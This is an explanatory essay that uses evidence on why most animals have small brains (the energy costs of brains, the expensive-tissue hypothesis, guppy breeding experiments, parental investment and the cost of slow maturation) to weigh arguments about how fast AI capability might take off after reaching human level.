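# What evolutionary limits on animal intelligence imply about how fast AI capability could take off

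## What is being inferred from animal evolution to AI?

Animals have had brains for more than half a billion years. In that time many lineages evolved good memories, a few learned to use tools, and one, the human lineage, developed science and technology. People who try to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often turn to this history because until recently it was the only example of general problem-solving ability growing from almost nothing to the human level. They mostly want to know about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff might last decades or months, and people use the same evolutionary history to argue for both.

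The reason to expect a takeoff at all comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than any human could. The better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

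The loop in his argument is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, uses the term very broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. By that definition the loop is already running, since AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices and now help write the code for new AI systems. An intelligence explosion is the narrower case in which progress keeps accelerating. Some definitions are stricter still. The one examined in the sceptical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* also requires the acceleration to cause a discontinuity in human history.

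Whether such a loop sustains itself and how fast it runs are separate questions. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It took that long only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late, from the slower decay of fission products. With the same average but no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The AI equivalent of the time between neutron generations is the time from one system to its successor.

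Natural selection is also a loop. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Selection favors traits, including intelligence, only so far as they add to fitness, which is an organism's expected reproductive success. Selection pressure is how strongly differences in a trait affect fitness in a given environment, so it can be strong for a trait in one place and close to zero in another. For example, bats that hunt in uncluttered places have relatively small brains, which *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) connects with high food needs and low mental demands.

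"Intelligence" is hard to define here because the word has to cover crows, people and computer programs. Yudkowsky defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation means steering events towards preferred outcomes, as a chess program steers towards positions where it wins. "Cross-domain" means doing this in many different fields, whereas bees are specialised for building hives and beavers for building dams. "Efficient" means doing it without a huge amount of time or calculation. By this definition, natural selection is also a cross-domain optimiser, but a very inefficient one. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) shows that the argument can do without the word "intelligence". It needs one capacity, such as programming skill, that helps a system build systems with more of that capacity, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises along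 with the first.

Even with an agreed definition, the choice of units would be a problem. Elo ratings, which rank chess players, are a logarithm of playing strength. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year therefore improves linearly on the Elo scale, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this case to show that neither description is obviously right. Likewise, whether intelligence rose steadily or faster and faster over evolutionary time depends partly on the scale chosen. The time it took to get from one recognisable level to another, such as from a mouse's to a human's, is a safer measure.

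### Two opposite inferences

The case for a slow takeoff is roughly that brains have existed for a very long time, in many lineages and environments, so something like human intelligence should have evolved repeatedly if intelligence were easy to increase. It evolved only once, so intelligence must be hard to increase, and AI developers will run into the same difficulty.

Few people have defended this conclusion at length. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he knew of nobody who had argued seriously and at length for an "intelligence fizzle", though he allowed that people who expect nothing to happen may not bother to write papers about it. James Miles's magazine essay *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024) comes close, arguing that natural intelligence can never exceed about the human level anywhere. But his reason is that once shared culture holds large groups together, natural selection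 has nothing left to act on and stops making anyone smarter. If he is right, this limits breeding populations but gives no reason to expect machines to stall, and Miles doesn't conclude that they will. He worries instead that AI will lack compassion.

The case for a fast takeoff starts from how poor a designer natural selection is. It has no foresight and no goal, yet it produced human brains, so engineers who can plan ahead and who want intelligence should get there much sooner. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the situation to flight: birds, bats and insects had shown that it was possible long before people managed it. They then lay the argument out in steps:

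1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept steps 1 and 4 but question steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is subject to a bias called an observation selection effect. Observers exist only on worlds that produced them, so people would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet even if it had failed almost everywhere else. Step 3 relies on optimism about what engineers can do, which has to be supported by evidence from outside evolution.

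The unevenness of the record doesn't clearly support a slow takeoff, either. If each gain in intelligence had taken much more selection than the one before, Yudkowsky expects that the leading species would have slowed down and others would have had time to catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none is far ahead of the rest in poison. That one species is so far ahead in intelligence suggests that gains came easily once they had begun. This is a reasonable argument, but it assumes that selection also favored greater intelligence in other species. If complex grammar would have been of little use to chimpanzees, they would not have evolved it, however easy it was to evolve.

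### Four explanations of the record

So a lot depends on why the evolutionary record looks the way it does. Bostrom and Sandberg, writing about drugs and other ways to enhance people, suggest a useful test for any supposed improvement: if it is so good, why have humans not already evolved to be that way? Its drawbacks may once have outweighed its benefits, it may serve human aims without increasing fitness, or evolution may have had no way to produce it. The same question about animals, why they have not evolved to be more intelligent, has at least four possible answers.

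The disadvantages of larger brains may have outweighed the benefits. Animals with larger brains need more energy and take longer to mature, and a newborn's head has to fit through the birth canal.

Better designs may be hard to find. Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme case in which workable designs are very rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life ever develops human-level intelligence. At the other extreme, small improvements lead all the way from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence.

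Most niches, or ways that species survive, may not favor more intelligence. In Yudkowsky's example, an animal that can already outwit a deer gains little from outwitting it more thoroughly. Where most animals die young, they also have little time to benefit from learning.

Physics may limit brains. Nerve signals are slow, and a brain can perform only about a hundred sequential steps per second, however many it runs in parallel.

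Yudkowsky distinguishes between how much more thinking a bigger brain gives an animal and how much more fitness that thinking gives it. AI developers care about how much ability they gain from an extra unit of hardware or research, which is much closer to the first. The demands of a large brain and a lack of niches that reward intelligence could have kept nearly every animal at a modest level even if adding intelligence was technically simple. Scarce designs and physical limits count more against a fast takeoff, because they would make intelligence itself hard to increase.

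| If this were the main cause | Prediction for takeoff | Does it carry over to machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger brains cost too much | Speed follows the budget: fast while developers can add chips and electricity, slower once they cannot | Partly. Computers need energy too, but they need not live on what one animal can eat |
| Better designs are hard to find | Slow, with each improvement taking more research than the last | Unclear. It does if good designs are rare in themselves, and may not if blind search was the problem |
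| Most niches do not reward more intelligence | No slowdown from this cause, because developers select for ability directly | Mostly not, as long as somebody pays for more ability |
| Physics limits brains | An early stop if the limit lies near the human level, otherwise little effect | The limits of neurons do not. General physical limits do, but probably lie much higher |

The second row matters most, but the record alone helps least with it. Natural selection can reach a design only through a chain of ancestors that each survived and reproduced, while an engineer can throw away a working design and start again. A species stuck for fifty million years may therefore have faced a problem that is hard to solve by any method, or one that is hard only when every intermediate step has to survive and reproduce.

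The third row supports a fast takeoff less than it seems to. If human ancestors pulled ahead because selection began to favour intelligence much more strongly, their leap would be a poor precedent for a sudden jump in AI. AI developers have been pushing for useful ability all along, so no similar change is still to come. The unrewarding niche also has an economic version. In the fizzle scenario that Yudkowsky sketches, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, find that the easy discoveries have already been made, and see no profit in making it smarter.

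As for physics, Chalmers finds it implausible that humans happen to sit at the upper limit of possible intelligence, or that human designers can match their own intelligence but not exceed it. That seems right, though AI could still stop well short of any physical limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several lower ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and a shortage of training data. A ceiling mainly determines how far progress goes rather than how fast, so AI could still quickly reach one far above the human level.

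The four causes can also reinforce each other. Shulman and Bostrom point out that weak selection for intelligence slows the spread of each useful variant, which delays any later variant that depends on it. Good designs would then look scarce partly because selection for intelligence was weak.

### Possibility, timing and speed

People use the evolutionary record to support three claims that are easily confused: that human-level AI is possible, that it will arrive by a certain time, and that progress afterwards will be fast or slow. Moravec, for example, drew a comparison with flight and concluded that engineers could match evolution's success with intelligence "in short order". Birds show that flight is possible, but they aren't evidence of how soon engineers could build intelligence.

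Chalmers is more careful and gives each stage its own premise and time limit. Human-level AI will come "before long" (within centuries), and AI more intelligent than any human will come "soon after" (within decades). Within further decades, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses the evolutionary argument only for the first premise. The last rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that this thesis could fail. For example, a 10% gain in one generation might yield only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above its starting point, and there would be no intelligence explosion. Human-level AI would still be just as possible and could arrive just as soon.

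Estimates of how much computation evolution used offer one very crude way to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within a single year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> floating-point operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could skip much of the waste in natural selection, but the saving might be 5 orders of magnitude or 25, and they saw no good way to tell. Even with an exact figure, a forecaster would not know whether the next big improvement would take ten years or ten weeks.

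A takeoff can be fast even if it starts late. Animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and modern humans evolved only several million years after that. Good's argument allows for the same pattern. He thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, of thought, or of both. Gaining that understanding could take any amount of time, and the intelligence explosion he described begins only once the machine exists.

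## Does the energy cost of brains explain why most animals have small ones?

The most common explanation for why so few animals have large brains is that brains use too much energy. An adult human brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates* (2018), a review, attributes most of this energy use to ion pumping. Neurons signal by letting ions (electrically charged atoms) flow through their outer membranes, and they have to pump the ions back to be ready for the next signal. They also use a lot of energy to make neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons.

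The brain uses an even larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. Part of the reason is that a mammal's brain finishes growing before its body does, so the young have a large brain in a small body (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, 2023). A brain that is still forming and pruning connections also uses more energy per gram than an adult brain.

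The brain also needs a nearly constant supply of energy. An animal that runs short of food can stop growing or delay breeding, but it can't reduce its brain's energy use in the same way. Interrupting the supply generally does lasting harm to the brain's development and performance. An animal therefore has to find enough food to support its brain even in the worst weeks of the year, not just on average.

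None of this proves that energy keeps brains small. Hearts use almost three times as much energy per kilogram as brains do, yet animals still evolved them. Brain size should depend on the marginal return, the extra benefit from one more unit of brain tissue. Selection should tend to enlarge a brain until another gram adds no more to fitness than the same energy would add if used for something else. If energy is the main limit, animals that evolved larger brains should have had to give something up or find more food. Biologists have been looking for signs of both for three decades.

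### The expensive-tissue hypothesis

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that human ancestors paid for larger brains by shrinking another costly organ, the gut. They called this the expensive-tissue hypothesis. It starts from an energy budget for the human body, which Aiello, in *Brains and guts in human evolution* (1997), gives for a 65 kg man who uses 90.6 watts at rest. These are the main entries:

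| Organ | Mass (kg) | Watts per kg | Total watts | Share of resting energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 16.1% |
| Heart | 0.3 | 32.3 | 9.7 | 10.7% |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 7.7% |
| Liver | 1.4 | 12.2 | 17.1 | 18.9% |
| Gut | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 14.8% |
| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.9% |

The brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut together make up just under 7% of the human body's mass and use almost 70% of its resting energy. In these figures, the brain's share of resting energy is a little lower than the usual 20%.

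Humans don't seem to use extra energy overall, which is puzzling given how much their brains use. The average mammal of human weight would have a brain about 1 kg smaller, running on 3.0 watts instead of 14.6. Yet the human basal metabolic rate, the rate at which a body uses energy at complete rest, is about what one would predict for an average mammal of that weight. Across mammals in general, species with relatively large brains do not have relatively high metabolic rates either.

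Richer food doesn't solve the puzzle by itself. Humans would get extra energy from it if they ate as much food as other primates do, but hunter-gatherers eat considerably less per day than smaller-brained primates.

If the body's total energy use is ordinary and the brain takes more of it, something else must take less. Aiello and Wheeler therefore compared human organs with those of an average primate of the same body weight. The five energy-intensive organs together weigh 4.40 kg, close to the expected 4.45 kg. But the brain is 850 g heavier than expected and the gut is 781 g lighter, at about 60% of its expected mass. At the rates in the table, the additional brain tissue uses about 9.5 watts, roughly what the missing gut tissue would have used.

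The other organs were much less able to shrink. The heart has to be big enough to pump blood around the body, and the kidneys to concentrate urine. The liver stores the glucose that the brain depends on, so a larger brain probably needs at least as much liver as a smaller one. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that offsetting the larger brain's energy use would mean replacing 19 kg of muscle, about 70% of the total, with tissue that used no energy.

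Gut size depends partly on diet. Leaves are hard to digest and require large fermenting chambers, while fruit, oily seeds and meat need much less gut. Aiello and Wheeler found that among 18 primate species, those with large brains for their body size tended to have small guts for their body size, with a correlation of −0.69. Red howler monkeys, for example, have large guts and small brains, and tufted capuchins have the reverse.

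Aiello calls better food a "prime releaser" of brain growth rather than a "prime mover". A better diet provided enough energy for a larger brain, but the advantage of having one may have come from something else, such as living in larger groups or needing to remember a larger territory. She allows that the search for better food may itself have favored intelligence. On either view, an animal that has to live on poor, bulky food needs a large gut, which leaves too little energy for a large brain. If that is right, diet alone would keep a great many species from evolving large brains.

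Some fossil evidence supports the hypothesis. *Homo ergaster*, an early form of *Homo erectus*, appeared around two million years ago with a brain of just over 800 cubic centimetres, about 70% larger than the average in the earlier australopithecines. It also had a narrower abdomen. Guts do not fossilise, so anthropologists infer their size from ribs and pelvises. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) also dates a reduction in gut size to about 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago, though the gut had not yet shrunk to its modern size. The review's main amendment to the hypothesis is a feedback loop in which more complex foraging, helped by cultural innovations, improved the diet, and the better diet supported larger brains, which made more complex foraging possible.

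Across primates, the link between brain size and diet seems real but modest. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.415 between evolutionary increases in brain size relative to body size and more fruit in the diet, so fruit accounts for about 17% of the variation.

### Do other animals trade guts for brains?

The best-known challenge came from Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler in 2011. Navarrete dissected mammals of 100 species, 23 of them primates, and weighed their hearts, lungs, livers, kidneys, spleens, stomachs and intestines. The team compared brain and organ sizes with body mass minus fat because, as CORDIS's *Big brain small stomach not any more* explains, fat makes up as much as half of some animals' weight in autumn. Mammals with larger brains had less body fat, but their guts and other expensive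 organs were no smaller.

Navarrete explains the fat result by proposing that fat and larger brains both protect animals against hunger. Fat is a reserve for when food is scarce, but an animal has to carry it. A larger brain may help the animal find other food when its usual food runs out, so it needs less fat.

According to National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?*, the link between brain size and body fat disappeared among the 23 primate species, and larger brains went with *larger* guts and hearts. Isler suspected a measurement error. Lemurs and some other small-brained primates store fat in unusual places, such as their tails. If the team missed some of that fat, they would have overestimated the animals' lean body mass. The brain and gut would then both look too small for the body, which would create a positive correlation between them or hide a negative one.

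Aiello and Wheeler replied that they had meant to explain humans and had never proposed a rule for all mammals. Their 1995 paper did say that the body could have met the energy needs of extra brain tissue in other ways. This defence is fair, but it leaves the hypothesis with much less support, because the correlation among 18 primates had been the main reason to think that large brains and small guts were connected. The human figures show only that one species has both. Aiello told Live Science, in *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, that the new data raised further complications and pointed away from any single answer.

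Another weakness of comparing species is that they differ in thousands of ways at once. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues got around this in 2013 by breeding large-brained and small-brained lines of guppies within a few generations. They let pairs breed, then weighed the parents' brains and kept the offspring of those with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. Large-brained females did better on a learning test that involved numbers, but the large-brained lines also had smaller guts and produced fewer young in their first brood.

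Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, tested whether the large-brained fish made up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting better, and found no difference in either. Large-brained females did grow more slowly when young, so the energy for larger brains seems to have come partly from growth.

The guppy experiment is the best evidence that a larger brain can *cause* a smaller gut, because the experimenters selected for brain size and the guts changed too. It is unclear how far this applies to other animals. Aiello told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

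In a later experiment that complicates this result, researchers bred guppy lines with a larger telencephalon, a region at the front of the brain, instead of a larger brain overall. These fish also do better on several cognitive tests, but *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* (2025) notes that nobody has reported smaller guts or fewer offspring in them. Enlarging one region of a tiny brain may take too little energy for anyone to detect the effects. Selection may also be able to add some ability for little extra energy by enlarging only the region that matters.

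The hypothesis has fairly good support in other cold-blooded animals but very little in warm-blooded ones. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that among the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika, species with larger brains have smaller guts and invest more in their young. Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, list further studies with the same result in frogs and toads and in an African freshwater fish with an unusually large brain. They also list comparisons of birds, of bats and of mammals that found no such trade-off. Bats with larger brains do seem to have smaller testes, which also use a lot of energy, but *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* notes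 that this doesn't hold for mammals in general.

The difference has a plausible explanation. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs* that a gram of brain uses about as much energy in a cold-blooded animal as in a warm-blooded one, but the rest of the body uses far less. The same increase in brain size therefore takes up a larger fraction of a cold-blooded animal's total energy use, and a cut in energy use elsewhere should be easier to detect.

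Their own study, however, did not find the expected trade-off. They collected Minshan toads at three sites on the eastern Tibetan Plateau, between about 2,600 and 3,400 metres above sea level, and expected toads from higher, harsher sites to have smaller brains and sharper trade-offs. Instead, brain size increased slightly with altitude, though the increase was not statistically significant. Toads with larger brains also tended to have larger guts, livers, kidneys, lungs and testes, even after the researchers adjusted for body condition. The only trade-off they found was between brains and ovaries, in females from the middle site.

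Studies of this kind, which compare individuals within one species, are a weak test. Some toads find more food than others, and a well-fed toad can grow more of everything, which could hide a real trade-off. Similarly, people with expensive houses often have expensive cars too, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

The same problem affects the first test in humans. Bezerra and colleagues scanned 70 healthy young women of South Asian ancestry in London. They estimated how investment in the brain affects investment in muscle and other organs, using a statistical model that tries to separate cause from correlation. The estimate was −0.41, which is negative, as the hypothesis predicts. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, so the data are also compatible with no effect. A more conventional version of the model gave a small positive estimate. The participants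 were mostly well-fed students, who had little need to save energy, and the study left out the gut because it moves too much to scan well. The study therefore provides very little evidence about the original hypothesis.

### Other ways to pay for a larger brain

Isler and van Schaik had already proposed a broader theory, the expensive-brain framework, in which the gut has no special role. An animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by keeping its supply steadier through the year. It can also spend less energy on other things, such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. In their review, Isler and van Schaik consider these possibilities one at a time, then test whether a combination explains primate brain sizes better than any single factor.

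The framework fits the evidence better than the original hypothesis, partly because it is harder to contradict. If the larger-brained animals in some group don't have smaller guts, they could instead grow more slowly or have smaller litters, and if they do none of these, they could be eating more. The framework needs predictions specific enough that evidence could contradict them.

One such prediction is that large brains should have evolved mainly in species whose parents invest heavily in each offspring. A brain uses energy from the start but is of little help in finding food until it has grown and the animal has learned to use it. A young animal that had to feed itself would therefore use more energy than it took in for a long time, and a larger brain would make the shortfall worse. Van Schaik and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem. Parents can solve it by supplying the energy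 through a large egg, a long pregnancy, milk or food.

Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, tested this on 2,580 species. Encephalisation is brain size relative to what is expected for an animal's body size. They used newborn size as a measure of how much parents had invested before birth or hatching. In mammals, birds and cartilaginous fishes (sharks, rays and their relatives), species with larger newborns had larger adult brains, after adjusting for adult body size. They found no clear overall relationship in lampreys, amphibians or ray-finned fishes, which include most familiar fish. Among species that abandon their eggs, newborn size and brain size did not evolve together in any of the four cold-blooded classes they tested.

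They also predicted that a large brain would be harder to supply with energy in a cold body. When a cold-blooded animal cools, its body uses much less energy but its brain uses only a little less, so the brain's share rises. In a smaller sample of 1,059 species, those with higher body temperatures tended to have larger brains, and the effect was stronger in species with large newborns. This may explain why hagfishes and coelacanths, which have large young but live in cold water, have small brains.

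Most sharks and rays are cold-blooded, yet their brains are about as large for their body size as those of birds whose chicks can feed themselves soon after hatching. Almost half of the cartilaginous fish species in the sample do more to nourish their embryos than lay an egg. A warm body evidently isn't essential for a relatively large brain if parents invest enough in their young.

The study shows that these traits evolved together, but it can't fully establish which caused which, because cleverer parents may also be better at gathering the food that large offspring need. Still, Song and colleagues made predictions that could have failed, and the pattern held over a far wider range of animals than the trade-off between brains and guts did.

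#### Did humans simply use more energy?

Aiello and Wheeler started from the observation that humans have an ordinary metabolic rate. Pontzer and colleagues challenged this observation in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) by comparing humans with the other great apes instead of with the average mammal. They looked at total daily energy use, which includes activity as well as rest. After adjustment for body size and physical activity, humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference came from humans' higher basal metabolic rate.

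A brain that runs on 14.6 watts uses about 300 kilocalories a day. The extra energy humans use each day compared with chimpanzees is therefore enough to run the entire human brain, with some left over for having more children.

Both findings can be true, because humans could match the average mammal and still exceed the apes. But apes are the better comparison for studying how human brains evolved. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was an ape, and a lineage that had raised its total energy use by this much would not have needed a smaller gut to free up energy for its brain, though a smaller gut could still have helped. Pontzer and colleagues also found that humans have the highest percentage of body fat among these species. That makes sense for an animal whose brain needs a steady supply of energy, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if human ancestors had given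 up fat to free up energy for their brains.

#### Cooking and the length of the day

Using more energy requires getting more of it, and there are only so many hours in which to eat. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, used this limit to explain why gorillas, with much larger bodies than humans, have much smaller brains. Their argument relies on an earlier finding that a brain's energy cost rises in proportion to its number of neurons. To stay alive, an animal has to satisfy roughly this condition:

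*hours spent feeding × energy gained per hour ≥ energy for the body + (number of neurons × energy per neuron)*

Raw plant food yields little energy per hour of eating. Once an ape spends most of its day eating, its energy intake can't grow much further, and any increase in body size leaves less energy for neurons. Great apes ended up with large bodies and modest brains. Human ancestors could have overcome this limit by gaining more energy per hour, and Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think cooking did this, beginning with *Homo erectus*. Cooked food is softer and easier to digest, so it takes less time to eat and yields more energy.

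The limit on feeding time is more convincing than the claim about cooking. The earliest widely accepted traces of controlled fire are about a million years old, roughly half the age of *Homo erectus*. Earlier fires may have left no trace, but cooking isn't the only way to get enough energy in the time available for feeding. Meat and marrow also give more energy per hour than leaves do, and stone tools make both easier to get. A mother who receives food from others can also support a child's brain without finding all the energy herself. Navarrete's team favoured a similar combination, together with slower growth and the energy human ancestors saved by walking on two legs.

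Having less muscle may also have freed energy for larger brains. Aiello and Wheeler dismissed muscle because it uses so little energy at rest, about 13 kilocalories per kilogram per day against 240 for the brain. But the body contains a lot of muscle, and Bezerra and colleagues note that its energy use can rise as much as a hundredfold during exercise. Humans have little muscle compared with other primates of similar size. In a comparison of ten other primate species, those with larger brains had less muscle.

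### How far does the cost explain small brains?

There is good evidence that brains use a lot of energy, but fairly weak evidence that a smaller gut supplied the energy for the human brain. Humans have unusually small guts, but a better diet would be expected to shrink the gut whether or not brains were growing. An animal that switches from leaves to meat no longer needs large fermenting chambers and saves energy by losing them. It could use that energy for a larger brain or to have more offspring. To show that the energy went to the brain, anthropologists would need to know how gut size and brain size changed over time, and fossils give only indirect evidence of gut size. Aiello also describes brain size as staying roughly constant from *Homo ergaster* until about 500,000 years ago. The change in diet two million years ago therefore can't explain the later increase without some further source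 of energy or some new reason to have a larger brain.

The energy that brains need can only partly explain why most animals have small ones. A gram of brain tissue uses about the same amount of energy in many different vertebrates, yet Song and colleagues put the variation in relative brain size at more than a hundredfold. An energy requirement that hardly varies can't explain so much variation by itself. But animals do differ in how easily they can supply that energy and how much they gain from using it on brain tissue.

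Some of the variation in brain size comes from how much energy animals can spare for their brains. Social carnivores such as wolves face many of the same mental challenges as monkeys, but their brains differ in size, and van Schaik and colleagues take such differences as evidence that energy demands limit brain size in some lineages. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* reports that American deer mice and African vlei rats have smaller brains in high mountain populations, where oxygen and food are scarcer, than in lower ones. The Minshan toads did not follow this pattern, so altitude doesn't affect every animal in the same way.

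To the extent that energy was the limit, small brains are poor evidence that intelligence is hard to design. But brain tissue uses a lot of energy partly because of how neurons work, so the energy limit is itself partly a design problem that remained unsolved in evolution. If neurons had evolved that did the same job with a tenth of the energy, many more animals could have had large brains. The energy use of brain tissue can evolve, and *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (2026) studies this in ants. Nobody knows how much less energy neurons could have used while remaining living cells.

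The rest of the variation depends on how much an animal would gain from a larger brain. According to a letter in the journal Inference (2021), most animals have the smallest brain that still lets them find food, avoid predators and compete for mates. A small brain is enough because their genes already encode much of the behaviour they need. Where the environment changes little between generations, or where generations are short, inherited behaviour works well and takes far less energy than a brain that has to learn everything. Even an animal with plenty of spare energy might then do better to produce more eggs than to grow a larger brain.

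## Why did selection not make more animals highly intelligent?

Yudkowsky works out the balance between brain tissue and other uses of energy with the immune system as the brain's competitor. Suppose that, in some species, a little more energy would add more fitness in the immune system than in the brain. Individuals with slightly smaller brains and slightly stronger immune systems would then leave more offspring, and the species would change in that direction. As immune systems improved, further improvement would matter less. As brains shrank, each remaining bit of brain would matter more. The change would stop roughly where

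*fitness from one more unit of energy in the brain ≈ fitness from one more unit of energy in the immune system*

The same should hold for muscles, guts and eggs. A species' brain size is therefore the size at which the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain balance, not the largest that natural selection could have produced.

Brain size is also poor evidence of how hard it is to increase intelligence. Two bird species could each have a ten-gram brain for different reasons. In one, an eleventh gram would make the birds much better at solving problems, but this would hardly help them survive. In the other, an eleventh gram would add almost no ability. Selection would keep both brains at ten grams, and a biologist who only weighed them could not tell the two cases apart. Only the second case suggests that adding hardware to an AI system will not help.

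Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets a human brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would add little fitness, or more neurons would add little thinking, selection should then shrink the brain and free the energy for other uses. But the brains of human ancestors grew, so Yudkowsky infers that larger brains added ability over that period and that the ability added fitness. That seems right, but it doesn't show how large the gains were, since brains can also grow because food has become easier to get.

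The equilibrium argument assumes that brain size keeps up with selection. Some biologists think it lags far behind changes in body size, or isn't an adaptation. Song and van Schaik (2025) give reasons in *Slowly but Surely* to think brain size can respond quickly to selection. Domestication has changed brain size in many warm-blooded species, and fish brains change within a few generations when experimenters select for brain size.

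The argument also requires brains and immune systems to compete. Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016), in *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, tested this on guppies from lines that Kotrschal's team had bred for large and small brains. They put 60 fish into pairs, each with one large-brained and one small-brained fish, and swapped a single scale between the two. Over the next eight days the small-brained fish rejected the foreign scale more strongly, which suggests stronger innate immunity, the body's immediate, general defence. Three weeks later the researchers repeated the transplant to test the defences that an animal builds up after exposure, and brain size made no difference. Larger brains therefore seem to weaken guppies' innate immunity, though perhaps indirectly, because the large-brained fish also have smaller guts and the gut may play a part in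 immune defence.

### The cost of growing up slowly

A large brain also takes time to grow and to fill with useful knowledge, and an animal may die before it benefits from either. Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on the 2012 paper, gave an example in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Suppose a small mammal or lizard has a 50% chance of dying every three months. If it took 30 months to grow up instead of three, it would have to survive ten of these periods:

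*(1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 2<sup>−10</sup> ≈ 1 in 1,000*

Shulman treats this as the factor by which the benefit of learning shrinks. But an animal that matures at three months also has to survive one such period, and only half do, so the slow developer's chance of reaching maturity is 1/512 (2<sup>−9</sup>) of that animal's. The correction hardly affects his argument, because slow developers that survived would still need to leave 512 times as many offspring to break even.

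The same delay of 27 months costs far less in species that live more safely:

| Time in which half the animals die | Share that survive the extra 27 months | Offspring per survivor needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% | 512 times as many |
| 1 year | 21% | 4.8 times as many |
| 5 years | 73% | 1.4 times as many |
| 20 years | 92% | 1.08 times as many |

No realistic gain in intelligence would make up for a long childhood in an animal that faces as much danger as a mouse, but a small gain might in an ape. Octopuses are an exception, since they are clever but most live only a year or two.

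The calculation treats the death rate as fixed, but larger brains may lower it. Song and van Schaik started from a puzzle about primates, in which large brains seem to slow reproduction by more than longer lives make up for. Across species, a brain one standard deviation larger for a given body size is associated with first reproducing 0.6 standard deviations later and a yearly birth rate 0.5 standard deviations lower, but a maximum lifespan only 0.2 standard deviations longer. The largest-brained primates reproduce so slowly that their populations could barely grow even if none of them died early.

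Song and van Schaik therefore looked for a benefit that earlier studies had missed. They gathered long-term records of female survival from wild populations of 18 primate species. Females of larger-brained species were more likely to survive to reproductive age, even though they take longer to reach it, and relative brain size had a stronger effect than body size. The difference had already appeared by age one, when a young primate's survival can hardly depend on its own intelligence.

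The likely explanation is that larger-brained parents are better at keeping their young alive. They watch for predators, give alarm calls and supply food, so the young don't have to forage in dangerous places. Another possibility is that selection in slow-breeding species favours cautious mothers, because young primates often die if they lose their mother. Caution would improve infant survival whatever the size of the mother's brain. Eighteen species is also a small sample, and primates may be unusual.

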